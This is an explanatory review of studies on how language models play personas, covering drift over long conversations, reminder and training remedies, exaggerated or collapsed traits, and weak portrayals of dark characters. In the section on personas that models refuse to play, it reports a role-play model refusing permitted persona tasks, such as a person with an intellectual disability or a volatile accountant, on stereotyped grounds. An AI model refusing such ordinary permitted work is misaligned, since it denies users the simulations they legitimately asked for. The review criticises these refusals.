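In 2001 the psychologist William Fleeson reported studies in which people rated their own behaviour several times a day for two or three weeks. The typical person showed nearly every level of every Big Five trait at some point, yet each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next. Fleeson therefore described a trait as a distribution of momentary states, such as how extraverted someone is being at a given time. He and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed this idea into Whole Trait Theory, which also tries to explain the states through people's goals and how they interpret their situation.

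In an invented example, a reserved parent rates 2 out of 7 for talkativeness on most evenings, 5 with an old friend and 1 at the school gate. "Reserved" describes the low average, but talking more with the friend is also part of the trait. A model playing this parent needs roughly the right average and spread, and it has to be talkative in the right company. It has probably lost the trait if its behaviour changes with the length of the conversation rather than with what happens in it, or if characters with different descriptions become hard to tell apart.

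### Personality, role and style

In May 2026, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, tested how much a character's apparent personality depends on the situation. They drew on Whole Trait Theory and related work. GPT-5.2 held ten-turn conversations with another model under every combination of three kinds of instruction:

- **Personality.** The prompt listed adjectives for a high level of one Big Five trait, or named no trait.
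- **Role.** The model was a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there.
- **Style.** The prompt told the model to make its expressions "as emotional as possible" or "as rational as possible", or left style open.

This gives 54 combinations, each with 20 conversations per language, for a total of 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated from 1 to 5 how strongly the character showed each Big Five trait.

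Their measure of effect size is ω² (omega squared), which estimates the share of all the variation in a score that one factor accounts for:

ω² = (SS_factor − df × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

SS_total is the sum of the squared differences between each dialogue's score and the overall average, and SS_factor is the part of that sum due to the factor. MS_error is the variance among dialogues with identical prompts, and df is the number of versions of the factor minus one. The subtraction removes the variation that chance alone would produce. A value of 0 means that the factor made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that it explained all the variation in scores.

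The table shows the results for the English dialogues. Each row compares the prompt for that trait with the prompt that named no trait. The remaining variation comes from combined effects and chance.

| Trait rated | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
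| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |

Telling the model to be anxious, tense and worrying explained about two thirds of the variation in neuroticism. Telling it to be kind, generous and sympathetic explained only 12% of the variation in agreeableness, while the style instruction explained 40%.

GPT-5.2 may still be good at acting agreeable, because the measure shows how much an instruction changed the score. Unlike neuroticism, agreeableness is already part of the assistant's default behavior. The style instructions were also worded more strongly. They called for as much emotion or reason as possible, while the trait instructions just listed adjectives. The agreeableness score may also be less reliable. When a second judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, rated the same dialogues, its scores correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. No human raters checked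 either judge's scores.

Nagao and colleagues prompted only for high levels of traits, so they did not test anyone reserved or cold. Such a character goes against the assistant default, so prompting for one might have a large effect, as it did for neuroticism. The style results are more relevant. With no trait in the prompt, the rational style made the model seem less extraverted, less open and more conscientious. The emotional style made it seem more agreeable, but less conscientious and less emotionally stable. A prompt that asks only for a rational manner may therefore also make the character somewhat more reserved.

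Some of the variation between roles looks sensible. With no trait in the prompt, the model seemed more conscientious when buying or selling an oven and more open when chatting, as a person might. When the prompt didn't specify a style, the extraversion instruction had about the same effect in all three roles. This is close to what Whole Trait Theory describes, because the character's behaviour changed with the situation while its difference from other characters stayed about the same.

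Other traits were less stable. The effect of the conscientiousness instruction depended heavily on the role, and in the salesperson role all the personalities except the neurotic one came out rather alike. Real salespeople may also resemble one another at work, but the study has no human conversations to compare. The neurotic character had the opposite problem. As a chat partner, it received the highest possible neuroticism score in every style, even when the prompt asked for as much reason as possible. Even a very anxious person has calmer moments, so this looks too consistent. (An earlier section described how strongly the story of a task can affect a persona's actions.)

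### A hundred rounds in character

Ten turns are too few to show whether a model can stay in character through a long conversation. *Persistent Personas?*, a December 2025 study, used dialogues of just over 100 rounds, where a round is one user message and one reply. It tested seven models, from small open ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, on eight fictional characters, including Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

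Each character took part in two types of dialogue. One was an interview, with questions such as "Can you tell me a little about yourself?" The other used ordinary requests that people had sent to chat models, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

The researchers also wanted to ask each model hundreds of test questions at different points in a dialogue, but generating a new dialogue for each question would have cost too much. Instead, they generated each long dialogue in advance and took ten opening portions of it, ranging from none of the dialogue to all of it. They placed each portion before every test question, so the model answered as if the conversation had just reached that point. Since the questions were the same at every point, any change in the answers must come from the conversation before them.

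The models played their characters less faithfully as both types of dialogue went on. An LLM judge gave later replies lower scores for knowledge of the character's background, style and staying in role. In a Big Five interview, the models' answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards the answers the same model gave without a persona. The decline was steeper when users asked for recipes and travel plans than when they asked about the character. A model playing the uninvolved parent might therefore stay in character longer in a conversation about the family than in one about fractions.

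The researchers also used a program that finds word combinations that distinguish one set of texts from another. At the start of the dialogues, "magnificent" was typical of Gaston, while phrases such as "as an AI" were typical of the model without a persona. By the end, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing patterns. The models were returning to the assistant default rather than behaving at random. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, began to answer a question about how to hurt someone as much as possible, but after 102 rounds of interview it refused to. The refusal is safer for users but out of character for Lestat.

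Larger models faded less, although even the largest changed significantly. All eight characters are well known and most are flamboyant, so a judge can easily notice when one becomes bland. Drift may be harder to notice in a detached parent, who is fairly bland to begin with and whose first sign of drift might be a friendly question.

### Other directions of drift

Models can drift away from the assistant default during a conversation. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns with models that had been given no persona, and tracked how far their internal states were from the default. The models stayed close to it while coding or helping with writing, but moved away when a user was working through emotional problems or asking philosophical questions about the model's self-awareness.

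The other speaker also influences the model's behavior. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of drift, had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other. Each copy had its own instruction, such as to reply in French or to be very happy. In each round, the researchers replaced one copy's message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the other copy's answer still followed its own instruction. Within eight rounds, the model followed its own instruction significantly less. It also gradually began following its partner's instruction, which it had never been given and presumably picked up from the partner's messages. A model playing a detached parent could likewise become warmer when talking to an affectionate child.

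Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text when it produces the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped each time the other side spoke. This shows only that attention and instruction-following decline together, but the 70B model followed its instruction for longer when the researchers artificially increased attention on the system prompt, which supports their explanation.

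### Stable answers, fading behaviour

If a model simply lost track of its persona, its description of itself should fade too. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personas based on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a condition that involves inattention, restlessness and impulsive behaviour. Seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received a description of an adult with strong, moderate or almost no symptoms, or no description at all. The model then talked for 18 turns with a partner who asked simple questions and offered no opinions.

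After turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in an ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three LLM judges, who had not seen the persona prompt, filled in the observer's version after reading the conversation so far. Both versions are scored from 0 to 36.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Judges, turn 6 | Judges, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
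| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Almost no symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports hardly changed as the conversation went on, but the judges saw fewer symptoms. For the persona with strong symptoms, the drop ranged from 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 5.5 for GPT 5.1. The persona with almost no symptoms stayed about the same, as expected if models drift towards a default with few symptoms.

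So the models could still use the description when someone asked about it. The prompt mentioned misplaced items and forgotten appointments, and a questionnaire about such things refers back to those details, while a friendly question about the working day does not. As with the questionnaires discussed earlier, a researcher who relied on self-reports would have missed the change in behaviour.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues list other possible reasons for the decline. The conversation may have moved on to topics where symptoms rarely show, the neutral partner may have given the character little to react to, and the LLM judges may rate a long text differently from a short one. Their ratings closely matched those of five psychologists on single stories about a working day, but nobody made that comparison for the long conversations.

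*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, September 2026), a study by some of the same researchers, makes some of these explanations less likely. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD for 28 turns. The judges rated each block of four messages separately, so each rating covered about the same amount of text. The conversation partner, a curious friend, kept the discussion on lectures, group work and homework. The average symptom score still fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale of 0 to 54.

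Some of that fall may be natural, since a student who has already told a friend about a forgotten essay has little reason to bring it up again. Nobody has recorded real students with ADHD having the same conversation for comparison. But a fall of more than 70% in 28 turns would be surprising in a person with ADHD, because the condition also affects how they converse, through interruptions and lost threads. Detachment may be less likely to fade naturally, since a parent can go on saying "Oh. Okay." for as long as the child keeps talking.

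### Training a model to stay in character

Developers can also train a model to keep to its persona. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simulated three kinds of people: a partner for casual conversation, a student with a preferred way of learning, and a patient with a mental health problem. Simulated patients with depression tended to break persona by becoming cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist.

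The researchers defined three measures of consistency, all of which rely on an LLM judge that answers yes or no.

**Prompt-to-line consistency** is the share of a character's lines that agree with the persona prompt. If *P* is the prompt, *r*ₜ is the line at turn *t*, *T* is the number of lines and *J* is 1 for "consistent" and 0 otherwise, then

C = (1/*T*) × Σ *J*(*P*, *r*ₜ)

An uninvolved parent who offers to spend the evening on fractions loses a point here.

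**Line-to-line consistency** is the share of a character's lines, from the second onwards, that don't contradict any earlier line. If a parent claims never to have owned a dog and later reminisces about owning one, the later line counts as a contradiction, even if the prompt doesn't mention dogs.

**Q&A consistency** uses questions about the persona, such as whether this parent takes an interest in schoolwork. After each turn, a model answers them from the conversation so far, and the judge compares its answers with the ones the prompt implies. This can reveal a gradual change of attitude that isn't obvious from any single line.

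Different measures of consistency can give very different results. When Gemma 2 2B played patients, 98% of its lines agreed with everything it had written before, but only 67% agreed with the persona prompt.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward. At each turn, the model wrote a line given the conversation so far, the judge scored it, and the training made high-scoring lines more likely. Training raised prompt-to-line consistency above the original model's by 58.5% in casual conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students. This method did better than two others, including ordinary training on example conversations, and the scores stayed high in dialogues of up to 60 turns.

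These are large gains for a small model, but the main test uses the same measure as the training reward. Human raters also found an improvement, but they checked only ten dialogues. People also disagreed a good deal about what counts as consistent. The paper gives two averages for agreement between human raters, 0.30 in a table and 0.06 in the text, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The reward also does not distinguish justified changes from unjustified ones. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that it treats identity as fixed and may penalise reasonable shifts in tone or opinion. A patient who slowly improves in good therapy could score lower for improving. A parent who answered "Oh. Okay." to everything, even to a child with a badly cut hand, might well get a perfect score on all three measures. Whole Trait Theory suggests aiming instead for a character whose behaviour varies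 about as much as a real person's and for similar reasons. That would require records of how people like the character behave in different situations, which the training did not use.

### Repeating the instruction

A simpler approach is to keep reminding the model of its role. When Abdulhai and colleagues generated their dialogues, they included a reminder to stay in role at every step and made the model try again when it broke role, yet the untrained models were still often inconsistent. They had no comparison without reminders, so the reminders may have helped somewhat.

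Li and colleagues had Llama 2 70B reread its full system prompt by inserting it before some or all of the user's messages. This reduced drift, and worked better than their attention method in the later rounds. But the more strongly they applied either method, the worse the model did on a test of general knowledge, and the repeated prompts took up much of its context window.

Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations. Some came at three fixed points in the conversation, while others came only when the judges' scores had moved far enough from where they started, up to five times. Each reminder applied only to the character's next reply. The table shows the average symptom scores and how much each method slowed the decline after reminders became possible.

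| Reminder | First score | Last score | Decline slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona", fixed points | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| "Remember your persona", after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt, fixed points | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction about specific behaviours, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

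Repeating the full description helped somewhat more than telling the model to remember it, and reminding the model when it showed signs of drift worked no better than reminding it on a fixed schedule. The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points between two ratings if a reminder came in between, and fell by an average of 5.2 if none did. The 5.2-point drop includes the steep early fall before the first reminder, so it exaggerates the difference.

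Despite those figures, it's doubtful that a reminder at every turn would nearly stop the drift. When Leins and colleagues gave the full prompt five times instead of three, the average fall between ratings only shrank from 2.19 points to 2.12. With the short reminder, it shrank from 2.66 to 2.40. They ran these conversations separately, so small differences may not mean much, and they didn't test a reminder at every turn.

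Part of the benefit may not depend on the persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions, in which models gradually stopped following strict rules about the format of their answers. A short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and showed it an example improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points. An exchange with the same structure but nothing about identity worked just as well. Following format rules is very different from maintaining a personality, and the reminder described an AI assistant, not a character. Still, tests of persona reminders should include a similar control, and Leins and colleagues did not use one.

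In their most effective method, a separate model read the last four messages and compared the judges' ratings of 18 symptoms with those from the start of the conversation. It then wrote two to four sentences on what the character should do more or less of in the present situation, rather than only repeating the description. For the uninvolved parent, the instruction might be: "You have asked two questions about school. The child is about to ask for help again, so say you're busy." Such instructions resemble the list of detached acts suggested earlier, but they adapt to the conversation.

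The 87% figure probably overstates how well this preserves a character. The monitoring model worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success, so it may have led the character to display those symptoms and little else. It also used the character's first few messages as its target, so its corrections would preserve any mistakes in those messages.

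## Traits played too strongly, too mildly or all alike

A model can keep up a trait for a whole conversation but show it to the wrong degree. It may exaggerate the trait in reply after reply (caricature) or tone it down (softening). A third error, collapse, occurs when a model behaves in much the same way whichever of several personas it is given.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates the features distinguishing its subject from others while keeping the subject recognisable. In one of their examples, GPT-4 kept to the topic of computers and electronics when writing as "a person", but wrote about identity when writing as a nonbinary person.

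Their measure of exaggeration uses software that turns the meaning of a text into numbers, and places the text between two reference points:

exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here *s* is the position of the text, *t* is the average position of texts written on the topic without a persona, and *p* is the average position of texts written in the persona without a topic. A score near 0 means the text resembles those written on the topic without a persona, and a score near 1 means it expresses the persona as strongly as those written without a topic.

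A model can also play an uninvolved parent too strongly or too mildly. In invented examples, a caricatured parent responds to news of a failed test with "I'm not interested in your school or your life", and to news of a sick dog with "Not my problem." A really indifferent parent would hardly bother to announce their indifference. A softened parent says, "Oh dear. I'm a bit busy, but we'll look at it later, okay?"

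Collapse means that different characters behave alike, so a single conversation doesn't show it. The uninvolved parent and the permissive one might both say "That's fine, don't worry about it," or the uninvolved parent might snap at the child just as the authoritarian one does. In the second case, the uninvolved parent is also too harsh, so the errors can occur together.

### Collapse in a simulated population

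Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, looked for collapse among 1,144 personas. Each had 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, hobbies and a low, neutral or high level of each Big Five trait. Four general-purpose models and four trained for role-play each answered a 44-question Big Five questionnaire as every persona. The researchers compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

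They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measured three things:

- **Coverage.** Around each real person, they drew a sphere just wide enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one simulated persona.
- **Clustering.** They compared the total distance from random points to the nearest persona (*P*) with the total distance from sampled personas to their nearest neighbours (*Q*). The score is P / (P + Q), which is about 0.5 for a natural scatter and approaches 1 when the personas form tight clumps.
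- **Complexity.** This estimates in how many independent directions the answers vary around a typical point.

The table shows six of the eight models. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait levels in the prompts and the questionnaire scores. The last column gives the gap between high and low personas, divided by the typical spread within each group.

| Respondents | Coverage | Clustering | Complexity | Fidelity | High–low gap |
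|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama 8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| HER 32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Most of the models produced clumps of similar respondents and left much of the human range empty. Adding more personas hardly helped. CoSER-Llama, an extreme case, chose the middle answer 83.7% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were varied and evenly spread, but they mostly fell outside the human range and had little to do with the traits in the prompt.

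The models that followed the trait levels most closely also exaggerated them most. Xiao and colleagues compare the gaps with those between groups of people, which are usually below 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because nobody chose those groups for being high or low on the trait. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4 on this scale. Qwen3 32B's gap of 13.7 is far too large even by that standard.

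Some of the clumping may also come from the prompts, which allowed only three levels of each trait, while real people fall anywhere in between. But Qwen3 32B also produced separate clumps when it answered from profiles of the 2,058 real participants. The study included no large commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it is weak evidence about them.

The same model's personas can seem alike in one task and varied in another. When the personas judged 131 moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama used a wider range of answers than any other model. That variety may have little to do with the personas' traits, because a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. The personas also wrote introductions of themselves. On average, 89% mentioned the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. MiniMax-M2-Her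 wrote the most varied introductions, but three introductions by the same persona differed from each other almost as much as introductions by different personas did.

### Personas that a model refuses to play

A model may reject a persona outright. Xiao and colleagues found that HER 32B sometimes refused to write an introduction for someone with an intellectual disability, citing policies against dehumanizing or stereotypical depictions of vulnerable groups. Such policies may be well meant, but they would leave these people out of any simulated population.

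Another refusal concerned an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness. The model's first reason, that an accountant needs an education, is reasonable. Its second was that such a volatile person might not suit "a stable accounting career", but neurotic, disagreeable accountants certainly exist, and the researchers had kept unusual combinations like this on purpose. They regard the refusal as stereotyping, because the model rigidly linked certain personalities to certain jobs. They give examples of refusals but no rate, so refusals may be rare.

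A model asked to play a detached parent might refuse to portray neglect, or it might fail to portray someone who is a devoted nurse but indifferent at home because those traits seem contradictory.

### Dark and light characters

Personality psychologists distinguish several unpleasant, or "dark", traits: Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), narcissism (self-importance), psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) and sadism (enjoying others' pain). A 2026 study in *Ethics & Behavior* by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues compared how these traits affect moral judgement in people and in language models. It also covered the "Light Triad" of humanism, faith in humanity and Kantianism, which means treating people as ends in themselves. A psychologist who helped create the Light Triad scale describes the results in Beautiful Minds' *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*.

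The researchers gave moral dilemmas to 404 people in China and collected 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, prompted to have one of the traits. They scored the answers with the CNI model, which, as *Beyond Trolleyology* explains, separates sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Each dilemma comes in several versions, and a norm forbids the action in some and requires it in others. Respondents score zero for sensitivity to norms if this difference doesn't affect their answers.

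People higher in Machiavellianism or sadism were less sensitive to norms, those higher in Kantianism were more sensitive, and those with more faith in humanity were more willing to act. The models got the general direction right, since dark characters were less sensitive to norms than light ones. But the dark characters scored close to zero, and Beautiful Minds reports that no actual person does. The four dark traits also produced basically the same pattern of answers as one another, and so did the three light ones, although the prompts explained how the traits differ.

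"Flattened" therefore covers both exaggerated traits and characters who are too alike, and the exaggeration may have caused some of the likeness. If every dark character scores almost zero for norms, that score doesn't distinguish a narcissist from a sadist. Apparently the characters didn't differ in how they weighed consequences or in their willingness to act either. The essay gives no effect sizes, so it isn't clear how similar the patterns were.

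In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied 318 people and found that the dark traits differed from one another in their patterns of moral reasoning and deception.

Other studies suggest that models can sometimes portray a dark trait to different degrees. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When AI "possesses" personality*, compared 4,832 responses from GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.0 with those of 370 people. They concluded that the models could simulate different levels of good and evil personality, and that the level affected their moral judgements. But when Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, gave models dark personalities in the Ultimatum Game, some models played in an extreme way or never varied their play.

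### Villains and egoists

*Too Good to be Bad* looked at written scenes instead of choices. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading models of the time play 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The models received a profile, a list of traits and a scene, along with an instruction to act as an expert actor. An LLM judge then listed every inconsistency with the character and rated each from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

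S = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × D_max + 0.15 × T

where *D* is the sum of these ratings, D_max is the highest of them and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the extra chances of error in a long dialogue.

| Moral level | Example or description | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or dubious methods | 3.14 |
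| Egoists | Put their own interests first, without necessarily meaning harm | 2.71 |
| Villains | King Joffrey in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists. Making a character malicious lowers the score by only another 0.09 points. An uninvolved parent would probably count as an egoist rather than a villain, so most of the drop would likely apply to that role too.

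Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit, manipulation and selfishness. As evidence, they cite Claude Opus 4.1, which ranked 16th of 18 models or settings at playing villains despite being among the best general chat models. But they didn't measure how much safety training any model had received, and DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3 Max ranked lower still.

Their analysis of individual traits is also inconclusive. Negative traits had an average penalty of 3.41, only slightly higher than the 3.16 for positive ones. "Loyal" had a penalty of at least 3.42 at every moral level, as high as the penalty for "manipulative" among egoists and villains. Each character had several traits, so a high penalty doesn't show which one the model missed.

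The models' mistakes are more informative than their ranking. In one scene, Maeve, a scheming fairy queen, tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of smiles and subtle provocations. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which Maeve insults Erawan and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". Claude's characters were hostile, but in a cruder way than their profiles described. Yi and colleagues think that safety training may penalise deceptive language more than plain aggression. A manipulative character may also be harder to write than an angry one, because the character's aims have to stay hidden.

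Somewhat newer models show a similar gap. Jun and colleagues tested models including DeepSeek V3.2 and OLMo 3.1, and every model scored lower when playing immoral characters. Their most controlled test changed only a character's motivations, or just the goals or moral principles among them, and this produced about half the effect of rewriting the whole character. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, but *RoleFUZZER* (2026), published in October, still tests for the problem. It includes a game villain who must stay threatening and contemptuous. Turning into a helpful assistant counts as a failure, but the villain must drop the menace at once if the player says the safeword "lantern".

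### Generic language

Personas can also differ in vocabulary but share a generic writing style. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) had six open models write short texts about a member of some social group, such as a German who is always on time, is not always on time, or loves fried chicken. The models wrote either as an AI assistant or as one of 11 personas defined by politics or generation, such as a socialist or a Baby Boomer.

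The researchers scored how concrete and how specific the words were, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and counted negations, because people tend to describe behaviour in more abstract terms when it fits a stereotype. Personas changed the wording. When the researchers compared texts about stereotypical attributes by hand, they rated the similarity between the personas' texts and the assistant's at only 2.7 out of 5. But the level of abstraction hardly changed. Average specificity stayed between 2.08 and 2.20 for every model and type of persona, and a "Millennial" described Millennials in much the same terms as personas from other generations did.

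Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were stereotyped. This goes a little too far, because the models' writing was roughly as abstract on fried chicken as on punctuality, so the measure did not single out stereotypes. There is also no obvious reason why a Baby Boomer should use more concrete nouns than a socialist. The result does show that a persona can change many words without making a text more specific. A generic uninvolved parent says "I'm busy right now," while a more individual one might say "I'm on the phone to the garage."

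### Suppressed traits or stereotyped ones

One explanation for these errors is that safety training suppresses unpleasant traits. If so, models should mostly make unpleasant characters too mild, play pleasant ones well, and get worse at unpleasant ones after that training. The other explanation is that models reproduce the stereotypes attached to trait words. In that case, they should exaggerate both pleasant and unpleasant traits.

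The best evidence for suppression comes from comparing OLMo 3.1 before and after training on people's preferences, because the model and the characters are the same. As reported earlier, faithfulness to immoral characters fell by nearly half. But Jun and colleagues found that immoral characters already scored 4.5 points lower than moral ones before this training, and 7.6 points lower after it, averaged over the judge's three scales. The earlier version had been trained on examples of following instructions, and some of those may also have discouraged immoral behaviour. So preference training widened the gap, but it isn't clear what caused the original gap.

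Suppression does not easily explain the dark characters who ignored moral norms almost completely, since a model that was holding back should have made them too decent. USC Dornsife, the University of Southern California college where Lulla works, reports that chatbots adopted sociopathic behaviour with little prompting and often went further than instructed. Sakai and colleagues suggest that safety training may have kept their models from clearly exploitative play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yet two of those models never cooperated when agreeableness was at its lowest, which looks exploitative.

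The light traits separate the two explanations more clearly, because models merged humanism and faith in humanity too, and safety training has no reason to suppress either. Training could still have helped merge them by teaching the model one general way of being good. The wide gaps that Xiao and colleagues found are averages over all five Big Five traits, most of which are harmless at either end. Nagao and colleagues also found exaggeration in their neurotic character, who received the highest possible score even when told to be rational.

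*The Personality Trap* (2026) also gives more direct evidence of stereotypes. When GPT-4o invented people with the highest levels of neuroticism or psychoticism, their demographics changed too. High psychoticism, which includes aggression and antisocial behaviour, was linked to non-binary identities, though nothing in the trait's definition implies this. Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026), in *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, likewise think that dark persona prompts activate associations from the training data rather than a coherent trait.

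Both explanations are probably right, but for different tasks. Choosing an answer to a dilemma takes one word and harms nobody, so a model can follow the stereotype to its extreme. A long scene requires the model to keep producing cruel or deceitful speech, which is closer to what safety training discourages. Both effects could then explain Claude's shouting match, with safety training suppressing the subtler malice and a stock villain replacing it. This is a guess, because no study here gave one model the same dark characters in both kinds of task, before and after safety training.

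For the uninvolved parent, the two explanations suggest different remedies. If the model is holding back, it may help to say clearly that the scene is fiction, though Yi and colleagues' models did poorly even when told that they were expert actors. If the model is following a stereotype of neglect, a stronger prompt would make the parent worse, and the writer should instead add details that don't fit the stereotype, such as a parent who never asks about school but always remembers to buy the right cereal.

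### When a caricature is good enough

Some uses don't need a trait to be played to the right degree. Cheng and colleagues accept that believability can be enough for entertainment, and a minor character in a game may need only one obvious trait, such as a father who says "Not my problem" in both of his scenes. A caricature can also be useful at the start of a training course, because students who have never met a hostile or withdrawn patient may learn to recognise one more easily from a plain example. They would later need to practise with subtler patients, or they might not recognise real ones.

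Researchers who use models in place of people have less room for error. Beautiful Minds repeats the suggestion that models could give a rough first guess at an effect's direction before anyone collects data from people. An exaggerated character does little harm to that guess, but it would make the estimated size of the effect badly wrong. Any comparison between traits that the model plays alike would also be badly wrong.

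## Whether the failure lies in understanding or in control

When a model is asked to play an uninvolved parent but plays a kind one, it may not know what "uninvolved" means. It may know, but fail to work out what such a parent would do next. Or it may be able to write the right reply but slip into its usual assistant manner anyway. A prompt-writer would address the first problem by explaining the word, the second by listing actions, and the third by finding a way to weaken the assistant manner.

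### Three explanations and their predictions

One possible explanation for the failure is that models lack the concept of detachment. People learn what detachment is partly from experience, such as talking to someone who doesn't look up. A language model learns mainly from text, so it may learn which words appear near "detached" without learning what detachment is like. If playing detachment well depends on understanding what it is like, a model that plays it badly should also describe it badly and misjudge examples of it.

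A second explanation is that the model has learned what a word means but doesn't use that knowledge when it is needed. A model playing the parent has to apply its knowledge of detachment while writing a reply about fractions, even though the child's message doesn't mention detachment. If this explanation is right, the model will answer questions about the trait correctly but still behave wrongly. This should happen even with traits that no developer has discouraged, and the behavior should improve when the prompt names the actions or has the model work them out first.

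According to the third account, the model has both the concept and the link, but its default assistant behaviour overrides them. It learned to write cold fathers in pre-training, but post-training made warm replies much more likely, and a short description doesn't shift the odds far enough. If so, the model should err mostly by being too warm, too helpful and too long-winded, and the errors should be worst when somebody asks for help. They should also shrink if researchers push the model away from its default without changing the prompt.

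More than one of these could be true of the same model.

### What models associate with abstract words

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, compared how people and models anchor the meaning of abstract words. They gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties, situations or associations for each, using the instructions from an earlier study of people. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, feelings and other internal states, social life, and verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about feelings.

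The researchers then checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, whereas the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better, and the models' answers were more similar to one another's than to people's. The human figures compare group averages, so a single person would also fall short of them, though probably by less.

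The gap nearly closed in another experiment, where models rated 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality and social content. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, compared with 0.89 between people, and larger models did better on this task. The models could evidently tell how emotional a word was when asked, but when they listed whatever came to mind, they didn't bring up feelings the way people do.

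Chlapanis and colleagues also examined two small Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into many separate features. They looked for features whose activity rose and fell with people's ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, and some features matched people better than the model's own ratings did. Choosing the best of many features inflates these correlations somewhat. Still, the models seem to contain information about sensation and emotion that their answers don't fully reflect. When the researchers held a "social" feature at a high level, the share of social properties rose by 14.7%, though they don't regard this as closing the gap.

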